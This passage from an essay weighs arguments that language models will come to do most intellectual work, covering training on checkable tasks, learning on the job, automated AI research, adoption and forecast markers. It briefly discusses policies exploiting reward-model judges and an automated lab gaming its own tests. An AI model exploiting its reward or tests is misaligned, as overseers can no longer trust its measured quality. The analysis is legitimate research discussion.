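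Early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra computing power because it began as a tiny part of total training. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that matching the jump from one numbered GPT model to the next would take roughly a million times as much reinforcement learning, which is infeasible if the total grows in proportion. He concluded that most of the benefit had come from teaching models to use longer reasoning, which takes extra computing power for every question.

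OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, so Ord inferred the rates from the slopes. His estimates also rest on a few benchmarks and on models released up to 2025. A better algorithm or a wider choice of tasks could change the slope. His argument is about how much compute improvement takes, not whether gains carry over, but if it is right, developers can't afford a separate large training run for every profession.

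In June 2026 Ord also argued that open-ended tasks may follow a separate curve with a lower plateau. Mathematics scores would then be a poor guide to how good models will become at open-ended work, because progress on that work could level off while mathematics kept improving. The results for General-Reasoner fit this idea, since its chat scores were about the same after training on 5,000 checkable questions as after training on 46 times as many.

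The opposing view is that checkability is a matter of degree, as the ratings of the five tasks showed, and that some habits are useful across the whole range, such as reviewing a draft or abandoning an approach that isn't working. If so, the benefit of training on checkable tasks would shrink gradually as the work became more open-ended.

Yin and colleagues' results give this view some support. Chat training with a reward model, without an answer key, raised the MATH-500 score by 7.6 points, nearly as much as training on mathematics did. With the reward model fixed, AlpacaEval scores also rose gradually as the prompts became more open-ended, from 34.3 for mathematics to 47.8 for mixed subjects, 54.0 for half mathematics and half chat, and 61.2 for chat alone. Mathematics training also improved chat, but by less than chat training improved mathematics. However, Qwen models can improve at mathematics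 even with random rewards, so the gain from chat training may partly reflect skills that almost any training would bring out.

In the same experiments, the plateau seemed to depend on the reward as well as the task. Chat scores stayed low when the reward came from checking answers, but with a reward model they were still rising at 5,000 chat prompts. Open-ended work could still have a lower plateau, because a policy trained for longer may start to exploit the reward model, and the judges were language models too. To separate the two explanations, a developer could train with each kind of reward using several amounts of compute, and have experts blindly judge the resulting work on the same held-out tasks. If the experts' scores leveled off under every reward while mathematics kept improving, the results would favor Ord's separate curve. If the scores leveled off only when the reward came from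 checking answers, the limit would come from the reward.

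## Weighing the arguments that language models will come to do most intellectual work

Carry-over from checkable tasks is one step in a longer argument, which concludes that language models will come to do most intellectual work. Supporters put the argument in different ways, but it usually rests on five premises:

1. Training on checkable tasks, with model judges for the rest, can make models good at work in general.
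2. A model can learn whatever is particular to a job while doing it.
3. It can do so without first spending years practicing in the outside world.
4. If models still lack some ability, AI systems that do AI research will soon supply it.
5. Organizations will hand over the work once models can do it.

The first three premises concern ability. The fourth is a fallback. If it holds, a failure of the first three would only delay the point at which models do most intellectual work. The fifth matters because a model that could write a company's legal briefs won't write any until the company decides to use it.

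Someone can reject a premise and still accept the conclusion. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that the best skeptical arguments are about how fast and how far AI will go, not the direction. Most of the critics discussed below expect AI to change intellectual work profoundly, but they doubt that current methods will be enough or that the change will come soon.

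### The bet on checkable tasks

According to Dwarkesh Patel, the labs' main research bet is to train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments. The tasks matter less than the general skills that models are supposed to learn from them, such as making progress on a vague problem for weeks despite mistakes. Optimists point to language processing, where training large models with enough computing power solved most of the problems that researchers once considered fundamental.

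In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis (March 2025) predicted that reinforcement learning would not "meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". He thought that feedback from model judges and longer reasoning might help in other domains, but only by a fixed amount. In his view, a model can solve the problems whose solutions appear in its training data, plus others very close to them. It may therefore do one task well but fail at a similar one that anyone capable of the first could do. More training would add more of these separate abilities without filling the gaps between them.

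Ruthenis didn't expect longer reasoning to solve mathematics, but said that if it did, the rest of his predictions might fail too. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Kai Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. This is only one theorem, but nobody had a solution that could have been in the training data, so the proof counts heavily against the idea that models only solve problems close to ones already solved. It counts much less against his prediction about work that is hard to check, because a computer can check a proof written in Lean.

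Benchmarks have the same limitation. In the comments on Ruthenis's post, one reader challenged skeptics to design a test of general ability that models wouldn't soon master, since models kept catching up with the tests people designed. Another reader, making a point similar to Wei's, said that popular benchmarks are easy to check, and suggested having models compete against average people at new games, find and complete jobs on freelancing sites, or earn a degree from an online university. A researcher working on a METR paper agreed that this was a big limitation of the paper and wanted to measure how models did at new games and freelance jobs.

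Tom Reed makes a different objection to the bet in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He accepts that training on an environment teaches the skill it contains, but thinks that developers mostly have to teach skills one at a time. As evidence, he cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. Mechanize says each environment takes an engineer about a week and addresses a single failure seen in a leading model. Reed argues that if skills transferred easily, labs would have shown much better evidence of it after more than a year of this training.

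Labs might still buy environments even if skills do carry over between tasks. In the carry-over experiments, training on mathematics improved chat about half as much as training on chat directly, so a developer who wanted the full gain would have reason to train on both. Building environments one at a time also needn't be slow. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's study of the US economy covered 17,951 work tasks. If each task needed 100 environments and each environment took an engineer a week, building them all would take about 36,000 engineer-years and cost about $18 billion, at an assumed $500,000 per engineer-year. A large industry could spend that over several years, and models could do some of the building.

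The estimate assumes that a week's work is enough to build a usable environment for any task. That is plausible for fixing a bug but not for choosing a business strategy. Reed's objection is therefore strongest for work that is hard to score.

### Judges that improve with the models

Supporters of the bet say that language models can judge work that programs can't score, and that the judges get better as the models do. They argue that a better judge can train a better policy, which can then become the next judge. Experiments such as Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of a weak and a strong judge support the first of these steps.

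Ruthenis's prediction of a fixed gain is a reply to this argument. He doesn't explain why the gain should be fixed, but overoptimization is a possible reason. Training against a given judge improves a policy only up to a point, after which true quality starts to fall. Improvement can therefore continue only if each new generation of models is also better at judging.

This step needs evidence because models don't reliably get better at checking answers as they get better at producing them. A developer training the strongest available policy also has no stronger model to use as a judge, though an expert's rubric or more reasoning time can still give the judge an advantage.

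A developer could test the premise by having experienced lawyers compare a fixed set of legal briefs in pairs, then asking each new model which brief in each pair is better. If agreement with the lawyers kept rising, the supply of useful rewards would probably grow too. If it leveled off while mathematics scores climbed, Ruthenis would look right about work that is hard to check. Even rising agreement would leave some doubt, since a judge can agree with experts on ordinary briefs and still overrate briefs that a policy has learned to tailor to it.

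### Learning during the job

No training program can cover everything about a job. A lawyer who joins a firm has to learn how the partners work, what the clients care about and which mistakes the firm has made. According to Patel, people often say that new employees aren't productive on balance for their first six months or more.

Optimists about current models think these models can learn such things from their context, the text and other material available to them while they work. Patel sets out this view before criticizing it. Models learn perhaps a million times less efficiently than people during training, but this matters less because developers can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions. Within a session, models learn much faster, and they have been getting better at it. If the context could hold six months of work, a model might not need further training to learn the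 job.

One problem is memory. Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token it has read. Patel estimates that an hour of video takes about a million tokens, which would fill 320 gigabytes. Six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours, would fill 320 terabytes. Patel doesn't consider memory the main obstacle, because a written record would be far smaller and researchers have found ways to compress the working data.

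Patel puts more weight on the difference between storing experience and learning from it. During training, the same Llama model retained only about 0.075 bits per token, roughly 35 million times less than it keeps in context. He thinks this kind of compression helps people as well as models, because someone who has learned a job has a few good intuitions about it and doesn't need to remember every conversation.

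Patel also doubts that skill at short tasks extends to very long ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that models may do worse on contexts longer than those they trained on. Patel took this as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, though he admitted he might be reading too much into it. The remark is weak evidence, because developers can also train on longer contexts.

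A more basic problem is that whatever a model learns in context disappears when the session ends. Patel estimates that labs use 30–50% of their computing power to serve users, and this does almost nothing to improve the models. He compares a model to a brilliant graduate student who keeps getting more case studies but has never had an internship.

### Learning from deployment

Patel proposes putting what a model learns at work back into its parameters, but ordinary updates need too many examples. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, does update one of its models from real use, but that model makes the same kind of prediction more than 400 million times a day. A single law firm couldn't supply nearly that much data about how the firm works.

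One method that might need less data is on-policy self-distillation. Suppose a model has worked at the firm for a week and has found out that a particular judge dislikes long introductions. The developer runs two copies of it. The "teacher" has the week's record in its context, and the "student" doesn't. Training then has three steps:

1. The student drafts a brief.
2. At each token, the developer compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to what comes next. After the first paragraph, for example, the student might give a 70% chance to more introduction, and the teacher only 10%.
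3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

After enough drafts, the student should write shorter introductions for that judge without having the record in front of it.

Nobody has to score the brief, and the student gets guidance on every token, whereas the group formula gives a whole attempt one number. Training the student to predict the week's transcript would teach it to reproduce everything that happened, including useless details, and this method avoids that. But once the student makes a serious mistake, the rest of its draft follows from the mistake, and the teacher's probabilities are no longer much help. One proposed fix is for the teacher to rewrite the draft from that point.

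Self-distillation needs no reward, but it assumes that the teacher has learned the right lesson. If the firm lost a case because of a weak precedent and the teacher attributed the loss to the introduction, the student would learn the same mistake. In Patel's sketch of how this might work by the end of 2027, an AI works with someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and only a thumbs up leads to training. This reward is based on human preference, so it can favor work that merely looks good, and one rating a week shows very little about which decisions helped.

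Patel therefore rejects the second premise for models that learn only in context, but he expects a version of it to come true. He thinks training on checkable tasks will make models competent enough to get real jobs, where they will improve at nearby kinds of work and then at others. The labs' bet would have succeeded, but by preparing models to learn at work.

### Whether models need practice in the world

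Reed's main argument is that models, like people, get good at most work only by practicing it, and that practice requires a record of what someone did and how it turned out. AI companies have no such record for most kinds of work, and in many cases none exists. He concludes that a lab can't train a model to be excellent at most work without first deploying models across the economy.

This argument relies on the distinction between doing a task and describing it. The internet contains a lot of advice about negotiation but few complete records of negotiations and their results. Reed compares training on this advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is an exception because the text programmers write is the work itself. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting models to their current level at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours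 of human labor. He thinks most other work is now in the position programming would have been in without the internet.

In some cases, the data can't exist until someone acts. Nobody knows how many people will buy a new product until it goes on sale, and customers often don't know beforehand whether they will buy it. Reed takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring out knowledge that no central planner could collect in advance. Patel gives similar examples, including court cases and elections, which developers can't replay in parallel as they can a programming task.

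One reply is to use simulation. In Patel's version, which he calls "dreaming", a model builds an imitation of the situation it is working in and practices there. The program EfficientZero shows how simulation can help a model learn more from a small amount of experience. It plays dozens of simulated games for each step it takes in the real one, so after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a person who had also had two hours.

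Reed answers that a simulated market can't contain preferences that nobody knows yet, and that an isolated model can't tell whether practicing in it leads to real improvement. The second point is weaker if the model gets occasional results from outside. Suppose a company simulates its market and then tries a new price in one city. If sales differ from the forecast, the company can correct the simulation and use it to practice many more decisions. But competitors may respond to the new price by changing their own, whereas an Atari game has fixed rules that a model can work out in two hours. Simulation can therefore reduce how much real experience a model needs, but probably can't replace it. Patel himself calls the idea speculative.

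Another reply is that better learning methods could let models learn as efficiently as people, so that they would need much less data. Reed objects that greater efficiency is no help when there is no relevant data. This is true before the model has acted, but a person who starts a new kind of business has no data on its customers either, and successful founders learn from the first few responses. The objection shows that a model has to act in the world to do such work well, but it doesn't show that the model must practice there for years beforehand.

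Reed anticipates this reply and asks how a lab could develop such a good learner. Its researchers, human or automated, would have to compare learning methods on a wide range of real problems, as happened in evolution. Labs have many problems to use, including unfamiliar games, new software and unpublished research questions. A method that learned quickly from these might or might not learn quickly in a business, so the disagreement is again about carry-over, in this case whether the ability to learn carries over.

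The order in which AI abilities have appeared fits Reed's account. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, notes that AI reached superhuman research before broad autonomy in the real world, although the labs were training for both. A model can practice mathematics entirely inside a data center. However, the order doesn't show how long real-world autonomy will lag behind research.

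Labs can also get data and feedback from outside. A commenter on Reed's essay expected companies to deploy AI first in industries where this is easy, and to train on feedback from managers there. Reed's argument allows for this. He disputes that a sealed data center could quickly become excellent at everything, but says the world almost certainly won't look normal in 50 years. He also notes that AI companies use their own AI for programming and for some marketing, communications and legal work, so they can collect data on these without anyone else's help. For other work, a lab could pay people to wear cameras and motion sensors on the job, though this would be expensive.

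If Reed is right, the third premise depends on the fifth. Models would get better at most kinds of work only as fast as organizations adopted them and agreed to share the results. He expects this to give a lot of bargaining power to whoever holds good records of real work.

### Automated AI research and three possible futures

The fourth premise would make many of these problems temporary. If AI can do AI research, it might invent the better judges and learning methods that the earlier premises depend on, and do so faster than people could. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described three possible outcomes in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

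| Future | Who does AI research | What limits progress |
|---|---|---|
| The trend stalls | People, with tools like today's | A missing idea, or too little computing power or energy |
| Efficiency gains compound | Mostly AI, while people set directions and judge results | The work that people still do |
| Full recursive self-improvement | AI, which designs its own successors while people oversee it | Computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods |

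Anthropic considers the first future unlikely because none of its measurements has started to level off. It thinks the evidence points to the second, and that the third is plausible. In May 2026, Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a chance of over 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Favaro and Clark consider an objection to their own evidence. Models now do much of the programming and run many of the experiments, but people still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust. If this judgement, often called research taste, matters most, models could do nearly everything else without being able to make progress on their own. Anthropic agrees that nobody knows whether current methods can produce this judgement in models.

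It replies that taste may be an ability like any other, which models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. It also argues that most progress doesn't depend on brilliant ideas. Researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and models are good at this.

As an example of such progress, a commenter on Ruthenis's post cited a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 21 separate improvements cut the training time by a factor of 15. Ruthenis answered that new technologies don't arrive this way, since nobody got from horses to cars by improving horses. He expected the crucial advance in AI to come from a line of research that was out of favor at the time. He could be right about the source of the biggest advances even if most advances are small. But the premise then depends on whether the missing abilities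 need a new idea or many small improvements, and nobody can tell in advance.

### How much people would slow the process

Anthropic also points out that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share people still do + share AI does ÷ how much faster AI does it)

If people still do 10% of the work and AI does the other 90% ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up would be only 10. The table gives the upper limit for other shares.

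| Share that people still do | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 67% | 1.5 times |
| 9% | 11 times |
| 1% | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times |

In the second future, Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, a speed-up of 100 or 1,000 times. Elsewhere, it describes setting the direction as a single-digit percentage of the work, which would limit the speed-up to between 11 and 100 times. To exceed that limit, AI would have to do part of setting the direction too, or help people do it faster. Anthropic has already met this limit. As its models wrote more code, people couldn't review it fast enough, and employees had more ideas for projects than the company could pursue.

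Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks people's share is much larger. His talk at a major machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), divides software engineering into deciding what to build, executing the plan and delivering the result. Writing and debugging code is part of execution, which was only about a third of the work to begin with. If AI did all the execution instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would work 1.5 times as fast.

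The two estimates are partly about different work, since Narayanan includes understanding customers and maintaining a product for years. They also lead to different, measurable predictions. Finished results should come many times faster as AI takes over writing code if Anthropic is right, whereas Narayanan's estimate implies that the time AI saves on code will be small compared with the time people spend on everything else.

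### Whether a lab could tell that it was improving

Reed thinks that an automated lab would run into trouble even if its AI researchers had excellent taste. Cut off from the rest of the economy, the lab could judge new models only with its own tests, so it would end up improving the test scores. His example is a model that tries to make its successor better at winning a presidential election but can measure progress only with a test called "Become-POTUS". His essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

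Some of the problem is chance. Suppose an automated lab tries 1,000 changes to its training method, none of which makes the model better at business strategy. If random variation in the test has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the 1,000 will still look about 3.2 points better than it is. The lab could catch this error by testing that change again on new questions. But if plans that sound thorough score higher on both sets of questions, a second test won't reveal that the new model only sounds more thorough.

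This objection is serious for open-ended work but much weaker for AI research, much of which has results a computer can measure, such as how fast a model trains or how well it predicts text. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, argued that the same methods should work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

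Reed and Narayanan can accept most of this, but they deny that better AI research would lead to excellence at everything else. Narayanan separates four achievements that people often treat as one: AI that builds its successor, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none of them implies any other. The first could range from a model that tries thousands of small adjustments and keeps those that work, as automated tools have done for years, to one that replaces the creativity of everyone in the world who works on AI. He expects automated research to improve speed and efficiency, which labs can measure, long before creativity, which they can't.

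Favaro and Clark do take that next step, and expect the skills of an automated AI researcher to transfer to the rest of science. They don't argue for this in detail, and it is another claim about transfer. But automated AI research could help with other work even if the skills didn't transfer. It could produce faster and cheaper models, which would let developers make more attempts, use stronger judges and train on longer tasks.

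The fourth premise therefore supports the first two better than it supports the third. An automated lab could plausibly invent a better way to learn from a week at a law firm, but it would still have to offer customers a new product to find out how they respond. Anthropic accepts limits of this kind even for the third future, and mentions that no amount of intelligence can reveal a drug's effects over decades of use before those decades have passed.

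### People and institutions

The fifth premise concerns what organizations do with capable models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in the models. They sort views of AI by whether people take seriously its potential to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles between capable models and real effects. Many AI executives take the potential seriously but pay little attention to the obstacles, while people who want technology to fit existing institutions do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously.

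They don't dispute that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between how well models do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also don't treat the obstacles as permanent. For example, if clinical trials prevent AI from getting new medicines to patients sooner, they want to know whether some tests could run on a computer and whether regulators could work differently.

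The argument for slow change draws on history. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan said that when factories got electricity, owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and changed nothing else, which achieved little. The large gains came when they put power wherever it was needed and arranged the factory around an assembly line. They also had to change how they hired and trained workers, and the whole process took about 40 years. He expects AI to require a similar reorganization of work and thinks that it has hardly begun, even in software.

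The obvious reply is that companies are adopting AI much faster than they adopted electricity. GitHub, the website where most of the world's programmers store their code, received about a billion changes in 2025. By the middle of 2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Anthropic presents this as part of a surge in code production. The increase shows that a profession can change its habits within a year or two, though not whether the software got better.

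Narayanan agrees about the speed but draws a different lesson from it. In a note on Anthropic's data, he observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. These companies release software somewhat faster than before, but it is unclear whether their users are much better off. He distinguishes between handing a task to AI and automating the process it belongs to. AI can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people with the work between tasks, which is hard to define but still essential.

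This is good evidence that adopting a tool doesn't reorganize a company. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because companies have only had capable programming agents for a short time, and early electric factories were disappointing too.

Reliability is another obstacle. Narayanan notes that an agent with 70% accuracy might succeed on the same 70% of tasks every time, or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task. In the first case, a company can give the agent the tasks it always completes. In the second, someone has to check everything, and a job with ten such steps would go right less than 3% of the time. His team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. At least for checkable tasks, developers can respond by running the same task many times and rewarding policies that succeed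 consistently. To do this for open-ended work, they would need a consistent judge.

A stronger reply to the historical argument is that existing companies don't have to change if new ones replace them. Reed mentions the writer David Oks's prediction that fully automated firms will displace more workers than established companies that adopt AI. He adds that labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI might enter industries one at a time and run the businesses themselves. This would also give them the data he thinks they lack.

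New firms wouldn't have to break old habits, but they would still have to learn how to organize a business around AI. In Narayanan's account of electricity, learning the equivalent lesson caused much of the delay. New firms would also face the same clinical trials, licensing rules and liability for mistakes. Narayanan also argues that a world where AI owns and runs companies would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy even if the AI behaved well, and that governments should prevent it. So he rejects the fifth premise partly as a forecast and partly because he thinks people can and should prevent such a world.

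He notes that machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed about the same. This counts against a prediction that translators would lose their jobs, but it doesn't show that people still do most translation. If language models translate 50 times as many words as people do, they do most of the translation even if every translator is still working.

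The same ambiguity affects the whole dispute. Narayanan expects knowledge workers to become like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. In Anthropic's second future, people similarly choose the direction and AI does nearly everything else. In both cases, language models would produce most of the work but people would still make the important decisions, so whether the models do most intellectual work depends on which of these is counted.

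## Deciding in advance what evidence would mark the change

People who define "most intellectual work" only after seeing the results can nearly always find a definition that fits. If a model writes most of a company's code, one reader can conclude that it does the engineering, and another can reply that people still decide what to build. To settle the question, both have to agree beforehand on a claim that could turn out false, including the work it covers, the threshold, who will judge it and the date.

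### Four meanings of "most intellectual work"

The table turns four common meanings into claims about one profession, law. Each invented case meets one claim and fails the other three.

| What to count | Claim that could turn out false | Case that meets only this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished without help | Models finish, without human help, tasks that took up more than half of lawyers' hours in 2025 | An agent handles the routine contracts alone, but lawyers write better ones, choose the cases and earn most of the fees |
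| Quality in blind comparisons | Experts who don't know the author prefer the model's work to an experienced lawyer's more than half the time | A model's briefs win, but only after lawyers have chosen the arguments and corrected several drafts, for which they earn most of the fees |
| Who chooses the questions | Models choose most of the problems that lawyers work on, and people rarely overrule them | A model picks a firm's cases, and lawyers do all the work on them better than it could |
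| Paid work | More than half of what clients spend on legal work pays for work by models | Clients mostly buy cheap contracts drafted by a model, although staff correct every draft and human-written ones are better |

The claim about tasks uses a fixed year because people take on new work as machines take over the old. It counts hours because short tasks can dominate a count of tasks. Suppose an office has 90 tasks that take ten minutes each and ten that take ten hours each. A model that finishes all the short ones has done 90% of the tasks but only 13% of the hours.

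Shares of spending and output can differ in the same way. If language models translate 50 times as many words as people do, at a hundredth of the price per word, they produce 98% of the translated words but account for only a third of the spending.

At OpenAI, some of these meanings already apply while others do not. In November 2026, Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the company's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. But according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, people still decided what needed doing, and high-level planning was only a small part of the agents' activity.

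### Why earlier markers disappointed

AI has passed many tests that people once expected to mark a turning point. In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. A commenter on *A Bear Case* cited his guess as one of several cases where researchers wrongly thought a task would require general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, mostly by searching huge numbers of positions. It could do nothing else, because winning at chess turned out not to require the abilities Hofstadter had in mind.

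Professional exams turned out to be poor markers for a different reason. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that qualifies American lawyers, but models didn't take over legal practice. The exam is useful for people because someone who passes it can usually do things it doesn't test, such as noticing that a client has left something out. A model that passes may lack those other abilities. The exam also supplies the facts and the question, while in practice much of a lawyer's work is finding the facts and identifying the question.

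Some markers are informative mainly when a model fails them. Anthropic describes reproducing a published study as a prerequisite for original research. On CORE-Bench, which tests this ability, AI systems went from about 20% to near-perfect scores in 15 months. A system that couldn't reproduce a study would be unlikely to produce a good one, but success doesn't show that it can think of a study worth doing.

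### What a good marker needs

A marker should use work that the model hasn't trained on. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. A high score on Excel tasks may therefore show only that a lab bought the right environment. Outsiders rarely know what a lab has bought, so the safest choice is work that first arose after training ended and comes from several unrelated fields.

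The evidence should also include work that is hard to score. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts models' time horizon on easily verified software tasks at about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks. At that ratio, a model with an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks, on the easily verified ones. Testing only on easily verified tasks could make the same model look ready to replace an employee.

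The judge should be someone who loses out if the work is bad. Anthropic's success rates for coding sessions come from Claude, which judges whether the agent clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections. An engineer who has to repair the software at night has more reason than Claude to look for faults. Even an expert's stated preference is weaker evidence than a real choice. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July 2026 that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. He knows the work, but he was praising his employer's product and gave up nothing by saying so. According to the same article, OpenAI was expected to offer few human internships. If OpenAI cut internships because it relied on the model, that would be better evidence, since the company would suffer if the model did worse work than interns.

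Finally, a marker should count human steering, including the time people spend choosing the task, explaining it, correcting the model and checking the result. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026. As eWeek notes, this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. OpenAI could raise the figure by running more agents on unneeded work.

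A law firm could meet all four requirements with new appeals. For each one, a lawyer and a model would write separate briefs, and the partner who has to sign the brief would choose between them without knowing who wrote which. The firm would log every minute anyone spent helping the model.

### Predictions already on record

Several people and companies have committed to markers, though few meet all of these requirements. Anthropic describes three stages that its employees move through as they gain experience. At first they carry out tasks that others specify, such as fixing an export button. Later they receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior employees decide which problems are worth working on, for example when choosing what a team should build next quarter. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude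 could work out its own method for an engineering problem but was still much weaker at choosing goals.

The ladder can't be proved wrong until someone attaches a threshold and a date to it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. That projection supplies a date, but "lead" would still need a definition, such as choosing more than half of new projects.

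In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning AI that completes clearly specified research tasks while people direct it. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Meeting the first goal is limited evidence about the second, because completing assigned tasks is different from choosing them. OpenAI also used its own metrics to decide that it had met the first goal. Outsiders could check the second if the company published, before 2028, how it would count the questions that models choose and how often people overrule those choices.

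Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is harder to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for predicting anything, but argues that it should have been more precise and made intermediate predictions. Without those, nobody can tell before the deadline whether the forecast is on track, and even then people may disagree about whether it came true.

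The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its three milestones more carefully. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the first, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) defines the other two.

| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median in April 2026) |
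| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The April date for the coder is out of date, since the group now expects the superhuman researcher in 2027.

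A company could reach either of the first two milestones and still need people. Suppose it would produce 100 units of software with both engineers and AI, 60 with AI alone and 40 with engineers alone. It would rather keep the AI than the engineers, so it has reached the Automated Coder milestone, but laying off the engineers would cut its output by 40%. The third milestone is much closer to the claim about finishing tasks without help, but it concerns what AI could automate rather than what organizations have delegated to it.

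No company is likely to lay off its engineers to test the definition, so forecasters need an indirect measure. The AI Futures Project originally used time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. In April, Kokotajlo had lowered the horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Revising a threshold in response to a new model is reasonable, but the threshold then can't serve as a marker set in advance.

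The group now prefers coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters subtract 1 and extrapolate the part above it. If the uplift is 2 and the part above 1 doubles every six months, the uplift will be 3 after six months and 5 after a year. Coding uplift is closer to what the milestone means, but engineers' estimates of their own speed can be wrong.

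Writing down probabilities helped the forecasters notice their error. In August, even their most aggressive model implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall AI progress by at least 1.7 times in November. In November, they concluded from a METR report on Anthropic that this had happened, and they moved their forecast dates earlier.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real progress with their group's scenario *AI 2027* and found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised to about 75% in July. The original 65% came from averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. Anyone scoring a set of markers should therefore choose how to combine them before seeing the results.

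### What Ruthenis predicted

In March 2025, Ruthenis recorded predictions that went beyond his doubts about work that is hard to check. He expected language models to be widely used tools by the 2030s, but not to become broad agents or engineers who work alone at ten times the usual pace. He thought reports of AI innovating by itself would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. He also predicted that companies making mass layoffs in favor of AI would lose out to companies that didn't. The last prediction is a particularly good marker, because a company that misjudges AI is harmed by its mistake.

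When a reader asked Ruthenis what would change his mind, he only linked to an earlier answer. A critic summarized that answer as an AI finishing a Pokémon game on the first attempt, solving coding, or making people unnecessary for decisions. The critic objected that such an AI would already be practically AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can), so the list contained no intermediate steps. Another commenter defended the list because easier tests, such as chess, had misled people before, but admitted that the warning might come only at the last moment.

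Another useful marker from the same discussion is whether AI could replace really good engineers at a leading AI company, so that a scientist could lead a team of AIs instead. The commenter who raised it thought this would probably happen, with a median forecast of 2028. Ruthenis was skeptical because he expected AI to lose track of long, complex projects.

Another commenter expected models to manage long tasks that a capable stranger could take over halfway through after reading the notes, but to keep struggling with work that relies on months of accumulated knowledge about one company or project. Comparing the two kinds of task would help show whether a model can learn a job or only complete a long series of familiar steps.

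### How late is too late

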